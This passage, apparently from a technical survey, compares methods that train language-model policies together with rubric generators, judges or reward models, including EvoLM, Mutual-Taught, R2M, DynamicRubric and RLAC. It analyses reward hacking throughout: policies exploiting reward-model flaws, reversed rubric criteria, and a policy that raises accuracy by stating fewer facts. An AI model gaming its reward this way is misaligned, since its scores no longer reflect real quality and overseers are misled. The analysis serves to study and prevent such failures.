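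In all of these systems, a person can read each version of the rubric and see which criterion changed. But the systems depend on the outside writer, which gets no reward for writing useful criteria and so doesn't get better at it.

### Training the rubric generator

Training the generator gives it that practice but adds a second skill to train. Training takes much more memory than running a model because it also stores a gradient and running averages for every weight it updates. Two separate models of the same size need about twice as much memory as one.

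Li and colleagues tested EvoLM with a single model for both roles and with two separate models, and the resulting policies had the same average score, 69.3% over twelve benchmarks. The separate generator's rubrics were slightly better at picking the best answer on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for evaluators (48.4% against 46.0%), but this didn't improve the policy. At this scale, sharing weights halves the memory with no measured drop in the policy's score. There could still be a small difference, since many of the other design changes that Li and colleagues tried moved the score by a point or two without a clear pattern.

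Using one model for both roles has a less obvious drawback, because training either role also changes the other. Li and colleagues describe the rubric generator as frozen during policy steps, but that is true only if it is a separate model or a saved copy. If the two roles share a model, a drop in the policy's reward could come from worse answers or from stricter rubrics. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* also uses one model for both roles.

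Ding and colleagues use one frozen base model with two adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior when switched on. One adapter learns to answer (the policy) and the other learns to write rubrics (the generator), so updating one leaves the other intact, and the setup needs far less memory than two full models. They also see an advantage in the shared base, because the two roles start at a similar level of ability, which should help the generator keep pace with the policy. But the shared base also means that, as in EvoLM, the answers and the rubrics will tend to contain the same mistakes, and training two small adapters is unlikely to correct them.

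The setup saves memory but needs a lot of grading. The judge scores every answer under every rubric, so eight answers and eight rubrics would take 64 evaluations per prompt, compared with eight when all the answers share one rubric.

*ARCO* (2026) trains the policy and the rubric model as separate models, using the same attempts at multi-step tasks. The rubric model also scores each step and is trained to make these scores add up to the observed outcome of the whole attempt. For example, if an agent makes two searches and then answers correctly, the three step scores should add up to the reward for a correct answer. This gives credit to individual steps without anyone labeling them, but unlike EvoLM, the method needs tasks with an observable outcome.

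A trained rubric generator can be reused after its training run ends. Li and colleagues froze theirs and used it to train two new policies. Qwen3-4B reached 65.2% with the generator's rubrics and 64.4% with rubrics from GPT-4.1, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 46.9% and 45.7%, respectively. The gains are small, but the generator is an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can run, and it replaced a commercial one. People can still read its rubrics, but they can't see in its weights why it now writes one criterion instead of another.

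### Retraining a reward model beside the policy

Some systems have no rubric and update a reward model instead. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity from the current model and refitting the model to that estimate. Here the hidden quantity is the distribution of answers that people would prefer.

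In the expectation step, the policy writes five answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The shortest answer with an above-average score becomes the preferred answer in a pair, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The policy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

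The maximization step retrains the reward model. For each prompt, it takes one answer from before the policy update, $y_{t-1}$, and one from after it, $y_t$, and treats the newer one as better. The new reward model is

$$r_t=\arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_t)-r(x,y_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

EvoLM's temporal contrast also assumes that newer answers are better. This assumption is most dangerous when the policy has raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The newer answers then contain more of the exploit, and the maximization step trains the reward model to score it even higher.

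Shi and colleagues added several safeguards. They keep the saved version of the policy that wins most often against the previous policy, and they stop if that version wins less than 60% of comparisons. They also discard pairs in which the older answer scores much higher. Both checks use scores from the existing reward model, so neither will detect an exploit that this model already rewards. More protection probably comes from restarting each round of reward-model training from the original weights and mixing in pairs that the original reward model labeled.

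The comparison with expectation-maximization is loose. Shi and colleagues write their overall goal as maximizing the expected reward of ideal answers, but a reward model could achieve that by giving every answer a higher score. The formula above prevents this because it uses only differences between scores. Any guarantee that standard expectation-maximization converges is therefore weak evidence about the actual training.

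The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and training raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated preference optimization with a frozen reward model reached 47.2%, even though its policy trained on more of the data. The reward model's average on RewardBench, an earlier version of the evaluator benchmark, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Essentially all of this gain came from reasoning questions, with almost no net change in chat and safety.

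Retraining a whole reward model every round takes a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that keeps most of the reward model frozen and passes it the policy's final-layer hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that a language model computes for each token as it processes text. A small trainable module picks out relevant information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own summary of the answer. A trainable scoring layer then produces the reward. The hidden states have little influence on the reward at first and more as training proceeds.

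After each policy update, R2M treats its highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as a preference pair and trains the small module and scoring layer on these pairs, without new human labels. The ordinary reward model was 72.3% accurate on held-out preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled. When Huang and colleagues added the untrained module, accuracy fell to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another. After training, it rose to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, produced weaker policies. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave worse results than using the ordinary frozen reward model. The hidden states therefore seem to matter, and using them adds little computation because the policy computes them anyway.

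R2M makes the evaluator harder to inspect. A rubric's criteria can be read, and an ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time. With R2M, two policies could write identical answers and get different rewards because their hidden states differ. In principle, training could also raise the score without changing the text. Huang and colleagues didn't report this happening, but someone reading only the answers couldn't notice it. The trained reward model also can't score an answer without a copy of the policy to supply the hidden states.

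URPO goes further and makes the policy its own reward model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, train a single model as both "player" and "referee". Some training examples contain a question and several answers that people or other models have already ranked. The model scores the answers, and its reward is Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orderings agree:

$$\tau=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

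$N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is that answer's position in the known ranking, with higher values for better answers. Four answers make six pairs, so if the model orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, its reward is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on these rankings and on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Open-ended prompts come in afterwards. The model writes eight answers to each, reads all eight together and scores them, and those scores become its rewards. Because the same model writes and scores the answers, only one model has to fit in memory.

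Lu and colleagues report a win rate of 44.84% on AlpacaEval and a RewardBench score of 85.15, higher than the 83.55 of a separately trained reward model, but these results come from different training runs. The run that scored 85.15 had no open-ended prompts, so the model never graded its own answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate was only 31.43%. A run with open-ended prompts but no reasoning problems reached 84.70 on RewardBench and 43.11% on AlpacaEval, so one model can probably both answer and grade well. Without the ranked examples, the RewardBench score fell to 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22, so URPO still depends heavily on outside judgments of what makes an answer good, even though it removes the separate reward model.

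### Changing only the text

A system can also keep all weights fixed and revise only written instructions. *SkillCoach* (2026) does this with rubrics for agents. A model drafts a rubric for each task from materials that include a known solution, then compares the rubric with a fixed collection of recorded attempts and proposes edits. An edit takes effect only if it meets four validation conditions. The process runs for at most six rounds and stops early after three rejections in a row or if the model proposes no usable edit.

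*SkillCoach* used 94 rounds for 28 tasks, with a minimum of three per task, so at least 18 tasks stopped after exactly three rounds. Under the stopping rules, this most likely happened because all three proposed edits failed, which would mean that most rubrics never changed. The first drafts might have been good, the conditions strict or the edits poor.

*DecoEvo* (2026) applies the text-only approach to both the model that solves tasks and the model that writes rubrics, developing written skills for each.

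Text-only revision needs no gradients or optimizer memory, and it works with commercial models whose weights are unavailable. Every change is readable and easy to undo. But the underlying model must already be able to follow the new instructions, which take up room in its input every time it runs. *SkillCoach* also depends on its recorded attempts, so the revised rubric may not cover a later agent's mistake if none of those attempts contains it.

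### Why the judge usually stays frozen

The table shows what changes in each system while training or revision is under way.

| System | Policy | Rubric text | Rubric writer | Judge or reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, by Shao and colleagues | Trained | Criteria added and dropped | Frozen | Frozen |
| *RARE* | Trained | Saturated criteria replaced | Frozen | Frozen |
| Capability-aware rubrics, by Zhang and colleagues | Trained | Criteria tightened or loosened | Prompted rewriter | Frozen |
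| EvoLM, by Li and colleagues | Trained | New for each prompt | Trained, same weights as policy | Frozen |
| EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues | Trained adapter | New for each prompt | Second trained adapter | Frozen |
| *ARCO* | Trained | Written by the rubric model | Trained separately | Same model as writer |
| Mutual-Taught, by Shi and colleagues | Trained | None | None | Retrained each round |
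| R2M, by Huang and colleagues | Trained | None | None | Small part trained |
| URPO, by Lu and colleagues | Trained | None | None | Trained, same weights as policy |
| *SkillCoach* | Recorded attempts only | Edited after validation | Frozen | Frozen |

Most systems with a written rubric freeze the judge. Li and colleagues do this so that any improvement in the training signal comes from the rubric generator. If the judge were also trained, a wider margin between two answers could come from a better rubric or from a judge that had learned to recognize the preferred answers and ignore the rubric. A frozen judge also keeps scores comparable over time. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the trained judge gave rising grades to answers that could not have improved.

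The judge also has to score every answer at every policy step. A frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters, like EvoLM's, can do this with little compute, and it needs no optimizer memory.

The drawback is that rubrics adapt to the particular judge. In EvoLM, a criterion earns a reward only if the small Qwen3 judge can use it to tell two answers apart. Li and colleagues tested how well the rubrics transferred by giving other judges rubrics from the trained and untrained generators and comparing the judges' accuracy on RewardBench 2. With the trained generator's rubrics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 62.4%. OLMo-3-7B, from a different model family, improved only from 40.5% to 43.9%, and Mistral-7B fell from 30.1% to 28.7%. Mistral did improve on a second benchmark, JudgeBench, so the rubrics can help outside the Qwen family, but much of their value seems specific to it.

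Training with several judges might make the rubrics more portable, but this evidently also depends on the reward. Li and colleagues trained generators with five small judges at once, using three versions of the reward. With OLMo-3-7B as the judge, one version raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 40.2% to 46.2%, while the other two lowered it to 38.0% and 31.1%.

A larger frozen judge is another option, but it did not produce a better policy in EvoLM. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 46.0% to 67.6%, but the policy averaged 69.0%, compared with 69.3% with the small judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge gave the weakest policy of the five sizes tested, at 66.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the rubrics matters more than the ability of the judge. That may hold for their benchmarks, many of which have short, checkable answers, but in Mahmoud and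 colleagues' medical runs, a stronger judge gave far less undeserved credit. A better rubric can make grading easier, but if a frozen judge passes answers that meet only half of a criterion, it will keep making that mistake throughout training, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

Systems that do train the judge usually tie it to evidence from outside the training loop, such as ranked answers in URPO and task outcomes in ARCO. According to Li and colleagues, Rubric-ARM trains a rubric generator and a judge together using labeled preference pairs. Mutual-Taught and R2M have no fresh labels of this kind and instead keep part of the original reward model. Mutual-Taught returns that model to its starting weights each round, while R2M never changes most of that model's weights.

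## What the rubric generator is rewarded for

Training a rubric generator requires a reward for rubrics. The policy writes new answers at every step and nobody has ranked them, so a rubric can't simply be rewarded for ranking them correctly. EvoLM supplies a ranking by treating the newer of two answers as better. Several other systems start by rewarding a rubric for giving different answers different scores, which they can measure without a ranking. A bad rubric can also do this, so these systems add further rewards, which can be exploited too.

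### Why telling answers apart comes first

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, justifies this starting point with a short argument. Take one prompt and $K$ answers that the policy has just written. Let $E_i$ be the score of answer $i$, and let $\alpha_i$ be its share of the total probability that the policy gives to these $K$ answers, so that the shares add up to 1. The average score is then

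$$J(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i E_i$$

Training changes the shares. If an update moves a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from answer $j$ to answer $i$, the average changes by

$$\Delta J=\varepsilon\,(E_i-E_j)$$

Moving probability from one answer to another changes the average score by the amount moved times the difference between the two answers' scores. In the burn example, answer C scored 0.9 and answer A scored 0.4, so moving 0.1 of the probability from A to C raises the average by 0.05. Any other change in the probabilities is a combination of such moves. When every answer gets the same score, as under a saturated rubric, moving probability doesn't change the average.

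The identity follows directly from the formula for an average, but it concerns the evaluator's score, not the quality of the answers. If a rubric gives a wrong answer 0.9 and a right one 0.4, moving probability to the wrong answer raises the average score as much as moving it to the right answer would if the scores were swapped. Since GRPO rescales the gaps between scores, their size matters less than whether the better answer scores higher.

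Because criteria saturate as the policy improves, DynamicRubric trains its generator on answers from the current policy.

### A reward for splitting the answers

DynamicRubric's generator starts as Qwen3-8B. It reads eight answers to a prompt and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and a frozen judge applies them. If $v_m$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $m$, and $w_m$ is its weight, the separation reward is

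$$R_{\text{sep}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,v_m(1-v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

| Answers meeting the criterion | $v$ | $v(1-v)$ | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 28 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.109 | 7 of 28 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 of 28 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 7 of 28 |

The reward for a criterion is proportional to the number of pairs in which one answer meets it and the other doesn't. The reward is therefore highest when half the answers meet the criterion, and zero when the criterion is saturated.

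Reversing every verdict leaves this reward unchanged, because $v(1-v)$ becomes $(1-v)v$. The scores do change. An answer that scored $E$ now scores $1-E$, so every difference between two answers changes sign:

$$(1-E_i)-(1-E_j)=-(E_i-E_j)$$

Suppose seven of eight answers about treating a burn recommend running water. The rubric generator receives a reward of 0.109 for a criterion that credits this recommendation, and the same reward for one that credits omitting it. Under the second criterion, only the worst answer passes, and the policy learns to leave out the water. The researchers acknowledge this problem and add a reward for correctly ordering a separate set of answers whose ranking is already known.

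Another weakness of the formula is that it averages over criteria instead of using the total score, so it can reward a rubric that gives every answer the same score. For example, a rubric might have two equally weighted criteria, "under 150 words" and "at least 150 words". If four answers are short and four are long, each criterion splits them evenly and the rubric gets the maximum reward of 0.25. But every answer meets exactly one criterion, so all eight score 0.5 and the policy learns nothing. DynamicRubric's instructions call for criteria that cover distinct aspects, but the reward doesn't enforce this. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem in EvoRubrics by rewarding the standard deviation of the total scores, which would be zero here.

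Averaging also discourages thorough rubrics. A rubric whose only criterion splits the answers four to four gets a reward of 0.25. If the generator adds an equally weighted criterion that fails only the answer recommending butter on the burn, the reward drops to 0.18. The generator therefore gets a higher reward by leaving that criterion out. DR Tulu's pruning has the same bias against criteria that catch rare but serious faults.

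Rewarding separation alone nevertheless worked well. On six benchmarks that test whether an evaluator puts the best answer first, the untrained generator averaged 37.8%. A generator trained only to separate answers averaged 56.9%, and adding the ranked answers raised this to 58.1%. Qwen3-8B probably knows in most cases whether a criterion describes a good or bad quality, and its instructions require that "yes" always mean good, so it mainly needed practice at finding differences between answers. The scoring also helped, because these benchmarks count a tie as a mistake. On JudgeBench, where the evaluator chooses between two answers, the untrained generator got 36.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties were probably common, and a generator could raise its score just by breaking them at random.

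### Writing the rubric before or after seeing the answers

The generators in EvoLM and EvoRubrics see only the prompt, while DynamicRubric's generator reads all the answers first. The argument for showing it the answers is that they can't make the best possible evaluator worse, because it can ignore them. But training may not find that evaluator. When the researchers gave two conventional reward models the competing answers as extra input, the results were mixed. One model rose from 52.1% to 56.1% on JudgeBench but fell from 64.7% to 60.6% on a benchmark of personal preferences.

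DynamicRubric gives an example in which training the generator helps its rubric distinguish a better answer from a worse one. A multiple-choice question from JudgeBench asks for the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence at landfall. The better answer models the storm as a rotating disk. The worse one assumes a rotation rate of 0.1 radians per second, which would mean the air 50 km from the storm's center was moving at 5 km per second. The untrained generator's four criteria were the right format, step-by-step reasoning, the correct formula and a focus on the question. Both answers met all four and scored 15. After training, the criteria included whether an answer gives its values for mass and radius, states the disk approximation and works out the rotation rate from the wind speed. The better answer then scored 53 and the worse one 24.

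None of the eight criteria that the researchers print requires a realistic rotation rate. The criteria give credit for steps that the better answer happened to include. A policy could learn to include all of these steps and still get the rate wrong.

The main risk of showing the generator the answers is that it can turn any feature that some answers have and others lack into a standard. DynamicRubric's instructions are meant to prevent this. They forbid copying facts, names or numbers from the answers unless the prompt contains them, discourage criteria about a mistake that appears in only one or two answers, and exclude formatting that the user didn't request. They also tell the generator to avoid criteria that take outside knowledge to check, which makes the judge's work easier but makes it hard to penalize factual errors such as a wrong dose or an impossible hurricane.

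Comparing answers also draws attention away from what they have in common. If all eight answers recommend butter for the burn, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. A generator that sees only the prompt might write a criterion forbidding butter, but all eight answers would fail it, so the generator would earn no reward for separating them.

Scores also become harder to compare over time, because 0.7 in one group and 0.7 in the next come from different criteria. This doesn't affect the update, but a rising reward curve no longer shows that the policy is improving.

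### Diversity and constructiveness

Ding and colleagues train the rubric generator on four equally weighted rewards. One is the standard deviation of the scores a rubric gives the policy's four answers, which would be 0.212 for the burn rubric. Another is the rubric's similarity to a reference rubric written in advance. The other two reward diversity among the criteria and usefulness for improving an answer.

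The diversity reward uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For a rubric with $K$ criteria and embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, it is half the average distance between two criteria:

$$r_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{k<l}\big(1-\cos(e_k,e_l)\big)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two criteria have similar meanings. If three criteria have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average distance is 0.5 and the reward is 0.25. The formula doesn't measure relevance, so a rubric for the burn question would score very well if its three criteria were naming a fruit, referring to tax law and rhyming the last line.

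The diversity reward didn't reliably prevent repetition either. Ding and colleagues print a rubric their generator wrote during training for a user who wanted references from systematic reviews on elimination diets for children with ADHD. It gives 8 points for saying that diet changes need medical supervision, 7 for stressing the need to consult a healthcare provider and 6 for encouraging professional advice. These near-duplicates account for 21 of the 40 positive points, while the only criterion about finding systematic reviews is worth 10. The generator seems to have adapted the medication example in its instructions, since the first ten weights are the same and in the same order.

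For the constructiveness reward, the policy revises each of its $M$ answers with the generated rubric $R_j$ in view. The reward is the average improvement under the reference rubric $R^*$:

$$r_{\text{cons}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[S(a_i',R^*)-S(a_i,R^*)\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the original answer, $a_i'$ the revision and $S$ the score. This reward can detect a reversed criterion, because following it should make the answer worse by the reference standard. But it tests the rubric as advice, and policy training uses the rubric as a test. "Covers every point in more detail" may be good advice for a thin answer and a poor criterion, since a judge is likely to pass almost any long answer. The constructiveness reward also shrinks as the policy improves. Once the answers meet the whole reference rubric, no revision can raise their scores, so this part of the reward disappears when the reference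 saturates.

The combined reward did not prevent all reversed criteria. Another printed rubric, for a question about urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling, takes off 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 for listing specific signs such as stridor, the harsh breathing sound of a narrowed airway. Yet it gives 8 points for examples of warning signs such as drooling. The positive weights add up to 32, so an answer that mentions stridor and tells the reader when to get emergency help loses 13/32, or 0.41. EvoRubrics asks for roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, so there are many chances for this kind of error, and one or two reversed criteria probably make little difference to the overall similarity with the reference. The policy's reward averages the scores from four rubrics per prompt, so the damage is smaller if the other three have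 no reversed criteria.

To measure each reward's effect, Ding and colleagues removed one or more at a time and retrained a policy with 4 billion parameters. With all four rewards, the policy earned 36.64% of the available points on the hard portion of HealthBench. The five versions trained with fewer rewards earned between 29.14% and 34.45%. They call separation the core signal, but also write that constructiveness and diversity had the largest effect on medical performance. Removing separation hurt results both in medicine and on general benchmarks. They ran each experiment only once, so the results are better evidence for using all four rewards together than for any ranking of them.

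They also tested a version without reference rubrics, which drops the similarity reward and measures the improvement from revision under the generated rubric itself. A generator can exploit this by adding a criterion that first drafts fail and revisions can easily meet. For example, "Thanks the reader for the question" would raise the score of most burn answers from 0 to 1. The policy still reached 34.00% on HealthBench, but on a second medical benchmark it scored 41.70%, down from 45.67% before reinforcement learning. Training on the fixed reference rubrics led to a similar decline on that benchmark, so the self-scored reward may not be the cause.

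### Agreement between rubrics

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, a different system despite its name, get a sense of direction by comparing rubrics with one another. One model writes eight answers to a prompt, reads them together with the existing criteria, and then writes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model removes criteria that it considers invalid, and a judge scores the answers under each remaining set. Let $\mathbf v_m$ be the list of eight scores from set $m$, and $\mathbf v_{\setminus m}$ the average of the lists from the other sets. The agreement is their correlation:

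$$\rho_m=\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf v_m,\mathbf v_{\setminus m})$$

The calculation leaves out any set that scores all the answers the same. A set's reward is the sum of its agreement (negative values count as zero), the share of its criteria that are valid, and a term based on the share that separate the answers. Invalid criteria also reduce the agreement and separation terms. Penalties apply to sets with more than ten criteria, very long text, or too many identical weights.

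If separately written rubrics rank the answers the same way, the ranking is less likely to be arbitrary. But the majority can be wrong. Suppose four of the eight burn answers recommend ice, three of the four criteria sets reward this advice, and the fourth rewards avoiding it. Each of the three mistaken sets has a correlation of +1 with the average of its peers. The correct set has a correlation of −1, so it gets no credit for agreement. It is also excluded from the policy's reward, which uses only sets with a correlation above 0.2. Only the set with the highest agreement can add criteria to the stored list for that prompt, so the mistake can persist.

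All four sets come from the same model with the same input, which makes shared misconceptions likely. Guan and colleagues write that "consensus itself does not establish correctness." Rewarding agreement also favors obvious criteria, such as thoroughness, which most sets will probably include. If only one set checks for a dangerous dose, its scores will differ from the others and its reward will fall.

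In one of their examples, a user asks how to store insulin. Differences between the answers led the generator to add criteria about storage times for different types, rolling cloudy insulin instead of shaking it, storing insulin pens and consulting the package insert. All four reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues found this imbalance alongside bloated answers. Here, however, human annotators in blind comparisons on 50 medical prompts found the policy's answers more concise than those of policies trained with outside rubric writers, though often less complete. A length penalty may have helped keep the policy's answers short.

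Guan and colleagues averaged three runs for each version of the reward. The two benchmarks in the table are both medical.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 45.13 | 53.75 |
| Without separation | 38.92 | 51.11 |
| Without agreement | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| No reward for rubric writing | 41.58 | 49.93 |

On HealthBench, training the generator without the separation reward was worse for the policy than not training it to write rubrics at all. Rewarding only valid, uncontroversial criteria does not train the generator to write ones that the current answers fail. On LLMEval-Med, removing the agreement reward hurt performance more than removing the separation reward, so the relative importance of the two seems to depend on the test.

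Separation and agreement together still let many bad criteria through. Three annotators with experience in medical rubrics examined the stored criteria for 20 prompts in a run without the validity check. They found that the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first pass through the training data to 39% after the fourth. Of the 192 criteria in the final lists, 30 conflicted with medical facts and 15 repeated existing criteria.

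### A critic whose complaints are checked

Some tasks allow a direct check instead of a vote. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic that reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then checks whether the answer fails in that way. If it does, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are swapped.

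Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion that applies to the prompt. If each verdict $R$ is either 0 or 1, this is the same as requiring the lowest verdict to be 1, so a single failure settles the matter. The critic's job is to find that failure:

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

The policy writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the critic chooses criterion $c$ to check. On eight-sentence biographies, training Qwen3-8B this way took 76,800 validator calls, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every claim.

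The two objectives are equivalent only if the critic finds a failure whenever there is one. At the start of training it missed some failures, and its criticisms were often minor or mistaken. The share of accurate facts in the biographies fell from 65.3% to 64.1% before eventually rising to 88.9%.

Experiments with a smaller policy show that training depends heavily on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, accuracy ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. Freezing the critic seemed harmless judging by accuracy alone, which reached 82.5%, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept training.

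| Biographies | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 |

With the frozen critic, the policy improved its accuracy partly by stating fewer facts, which Wu and colleagues regard as an artificial gain. The trained critic led to biographies with roughly five additional facts each, but about one of those five was wrong. Which policy is better depends on how much a reader minds errors. The code experiments favor the trained critic more clearly. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

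A complaint that the validator confirms can still be a poor criterion. The critic earns the same reward for a wrong birth month as for an invented criminal conviction, so training encourages it to look for whatever is easiest to prove. The critic can also exploit gaps in the validator, which checks biographies against Wikipedia and may count a true fact as a failure if Wikipedia lacks it. A policy trained on such complaints would learn to leave out obscure facts.

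A complaint can also be accurate but irrelevant. Any validator would confirm that nearly every answer about burns "does not mention penguins". *RLAC* rules out such complaints by limiting the critic to claims that appear in the biography or to test cases for the program. Open-ended advice has no similar limit to separate legitimate requirements from invented ones.

The critic's reward also conflicts with the need to tell answers apart. If the critic found a genuine failure in every answer, it would earn the maximum reward, but all the answers would score 0. Wu and colleagues train the policy on pairs of passing and failing answers, so there would be no pairs to train on and the policy would not be updated. Their critic never came close to this. By the sixteenth round of biography training, about 60% of the claims it challenged turned out to be correct.

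## When the policy and the rubric are updated

In co-evolution, an update to one side changes what the other has to learn. For example, EvoLM's criterion "the answer is 144" produces little margin between newer and older answers once the older ones are also 144. The policy can also train for many steps on criteria that the generator is about to drop. The designer has to decide how long to train one side before switching to the other, or whether to update both at once. In one small mathematical game, that choice alone determines whether the two sides diverge.

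### Simultaneous and alternating steps in a simple game

Take the function $f(x,y)=xy$. One player controls $x$ and wants $f$ to be small, and the other controls $y$ and wants it to be large. At $x=y=0$, neither player can gain by moving alone, which makes this point an equilibrium. Each player improves by gradient steps, meaning small moves in the direction that helps most given where the other player is. If both move at the same time with step size $\eta$, their new positions are

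$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x$$

Squaring both and adding them cancels the mixed terms and leaves

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. Smaller steps slow this down but never stop it.

If the players take turns, the second reacts to the first one's new position, so $y'=y+\eta x'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ then stays constant, and for step sizes below 2 the players therefore keep circling the equilibrium on an ellipse. The table starts from $x=1$, $y=0$ with a step size of 0.5.

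| Rounds | Distance, both at once | Distance, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2.44 | 1.15 |
| 100 | about 70,000 | between 0.89 and 1.15 |

Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, proved that in games of this kind with any number of variables, simultaneous steps diverge and alternating steps stay bounded. (They put no limit on the step size for alternating play, but one is needed, since a step of 3 takes the players from (1, 0) to (1, 3) and then to (−8, −21).) The conserved quantity and the limit on the step size come from Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. They also explain the difference geometrically. With infinitely small steps, the players would move around a circle, but a simultaneous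 step of any real size follows the tangent and so lands outside the circle.

Alternating updates keep the players from diverging but don't bring them to the equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues reached it by also reversing half of one player's previous move at every step, a technique called negative momentum. This worked with alternating updates but failed with simultaneous ones.

The game also shows why a turn can be too long. While $y$ is fixed, 50 steps by the first player equal one step 50 times as large. With a step size of 0.05, turns of 20 steps act like single steps of 1, and the players keep circling. Turns of 50 steps act like single steps of 2.5, and the players diverge even though they alternate.

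### How far the analogy holds

In $f(x,y)=xy$, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and nothing else pulls either of them toward zero. Gidel and colleagues also describe games in between pure opposition and pure cooperation, such as

$$\alpha x^2+(1-\alpha)xy-\alpha y^2$$

where each player has some reason of its own to stay near zero. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a step size of 0.5, even simultaneous steps shrink the distance by about 11% per round. Divergence at every step size is thus a feature of pure opposition. Alternation can still help in milder games. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) reports experiments on randomly generated games with 100 and 1,000 dimensions, in which alternating updates converged faster than simultaneous ones. In two of the games, only the alternating updates converged.

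Most policy–rubric training is far from purely adversarial. RLAC comes closest, since its critic earns 1 exactly when the policy earns 0. EvoLM's generator is rewarded when newer answers outscore older ones, so real improvement in the policy makes the generator's task easier. EvoRubrics combines opposition and cooperation. Its generator's separation reward depends on differences between answers, which disappear if the policy writes only good ones, but both sides gain when following the rubric improves an answer. The spiral in the table can therefore happen, but it is a poor prediction of how these systems will behave.

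Updating the policy and the rubric generator at the same time can cause trouble even when they share an objective. Suppose two people stand one meter apart and each wants to be where the other is. If both step across at once, they are still a meter apart. If only one moves, they meet. This may be the better analogy for rubrics, because a generator that learns from one batch of answers can end up with criteria for mistakes that the policy has just stopped making. Smaller steps would also solve the problem, and language models already train with very small ones. EvoLM, for example, uses a learning rate of one millionth.

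### Training the judge before the generator

Rubric-ARM alternates between training a rubric generator and training a judge, without involving the policy. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start both models from Qwen3-8B and first train them to imitate example rubrics and judgments. They then use reinforcement learning on preference pairs with labels from an existing dataset.

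Each cycle trains the judge first and then the rubric generator. The generator writes one rubric for each pair of answers, the trainer stores it, and the judge learns to pick the preferred answer under that rubric. The judge then stays fixed while the generator learns. A new rubric earns 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer with it and 0 if not. Xu and colleagues ran three cycles, each on a fresh part of the data, and used the finished evaluator to train a policy only after the last one.

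The two models share a goal, so the circling in the $xy$ game is no argument for this schedule. Xu and colleagues argue from noise instead. In their analysis, a gradient estimate is the reward multiplied by a vector $u$, the direction in which the weights have to move to make the sampled text more likely. The variance of the estimate measures how much it jumps around from sample to sample. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right under rubric $r$. With the rubric held fixed, the variance of the judge's gradient is

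$$p(r)\big(1-p(r)\big)\,\|u_j\|^2$$

and the variance of the generator's gradient is

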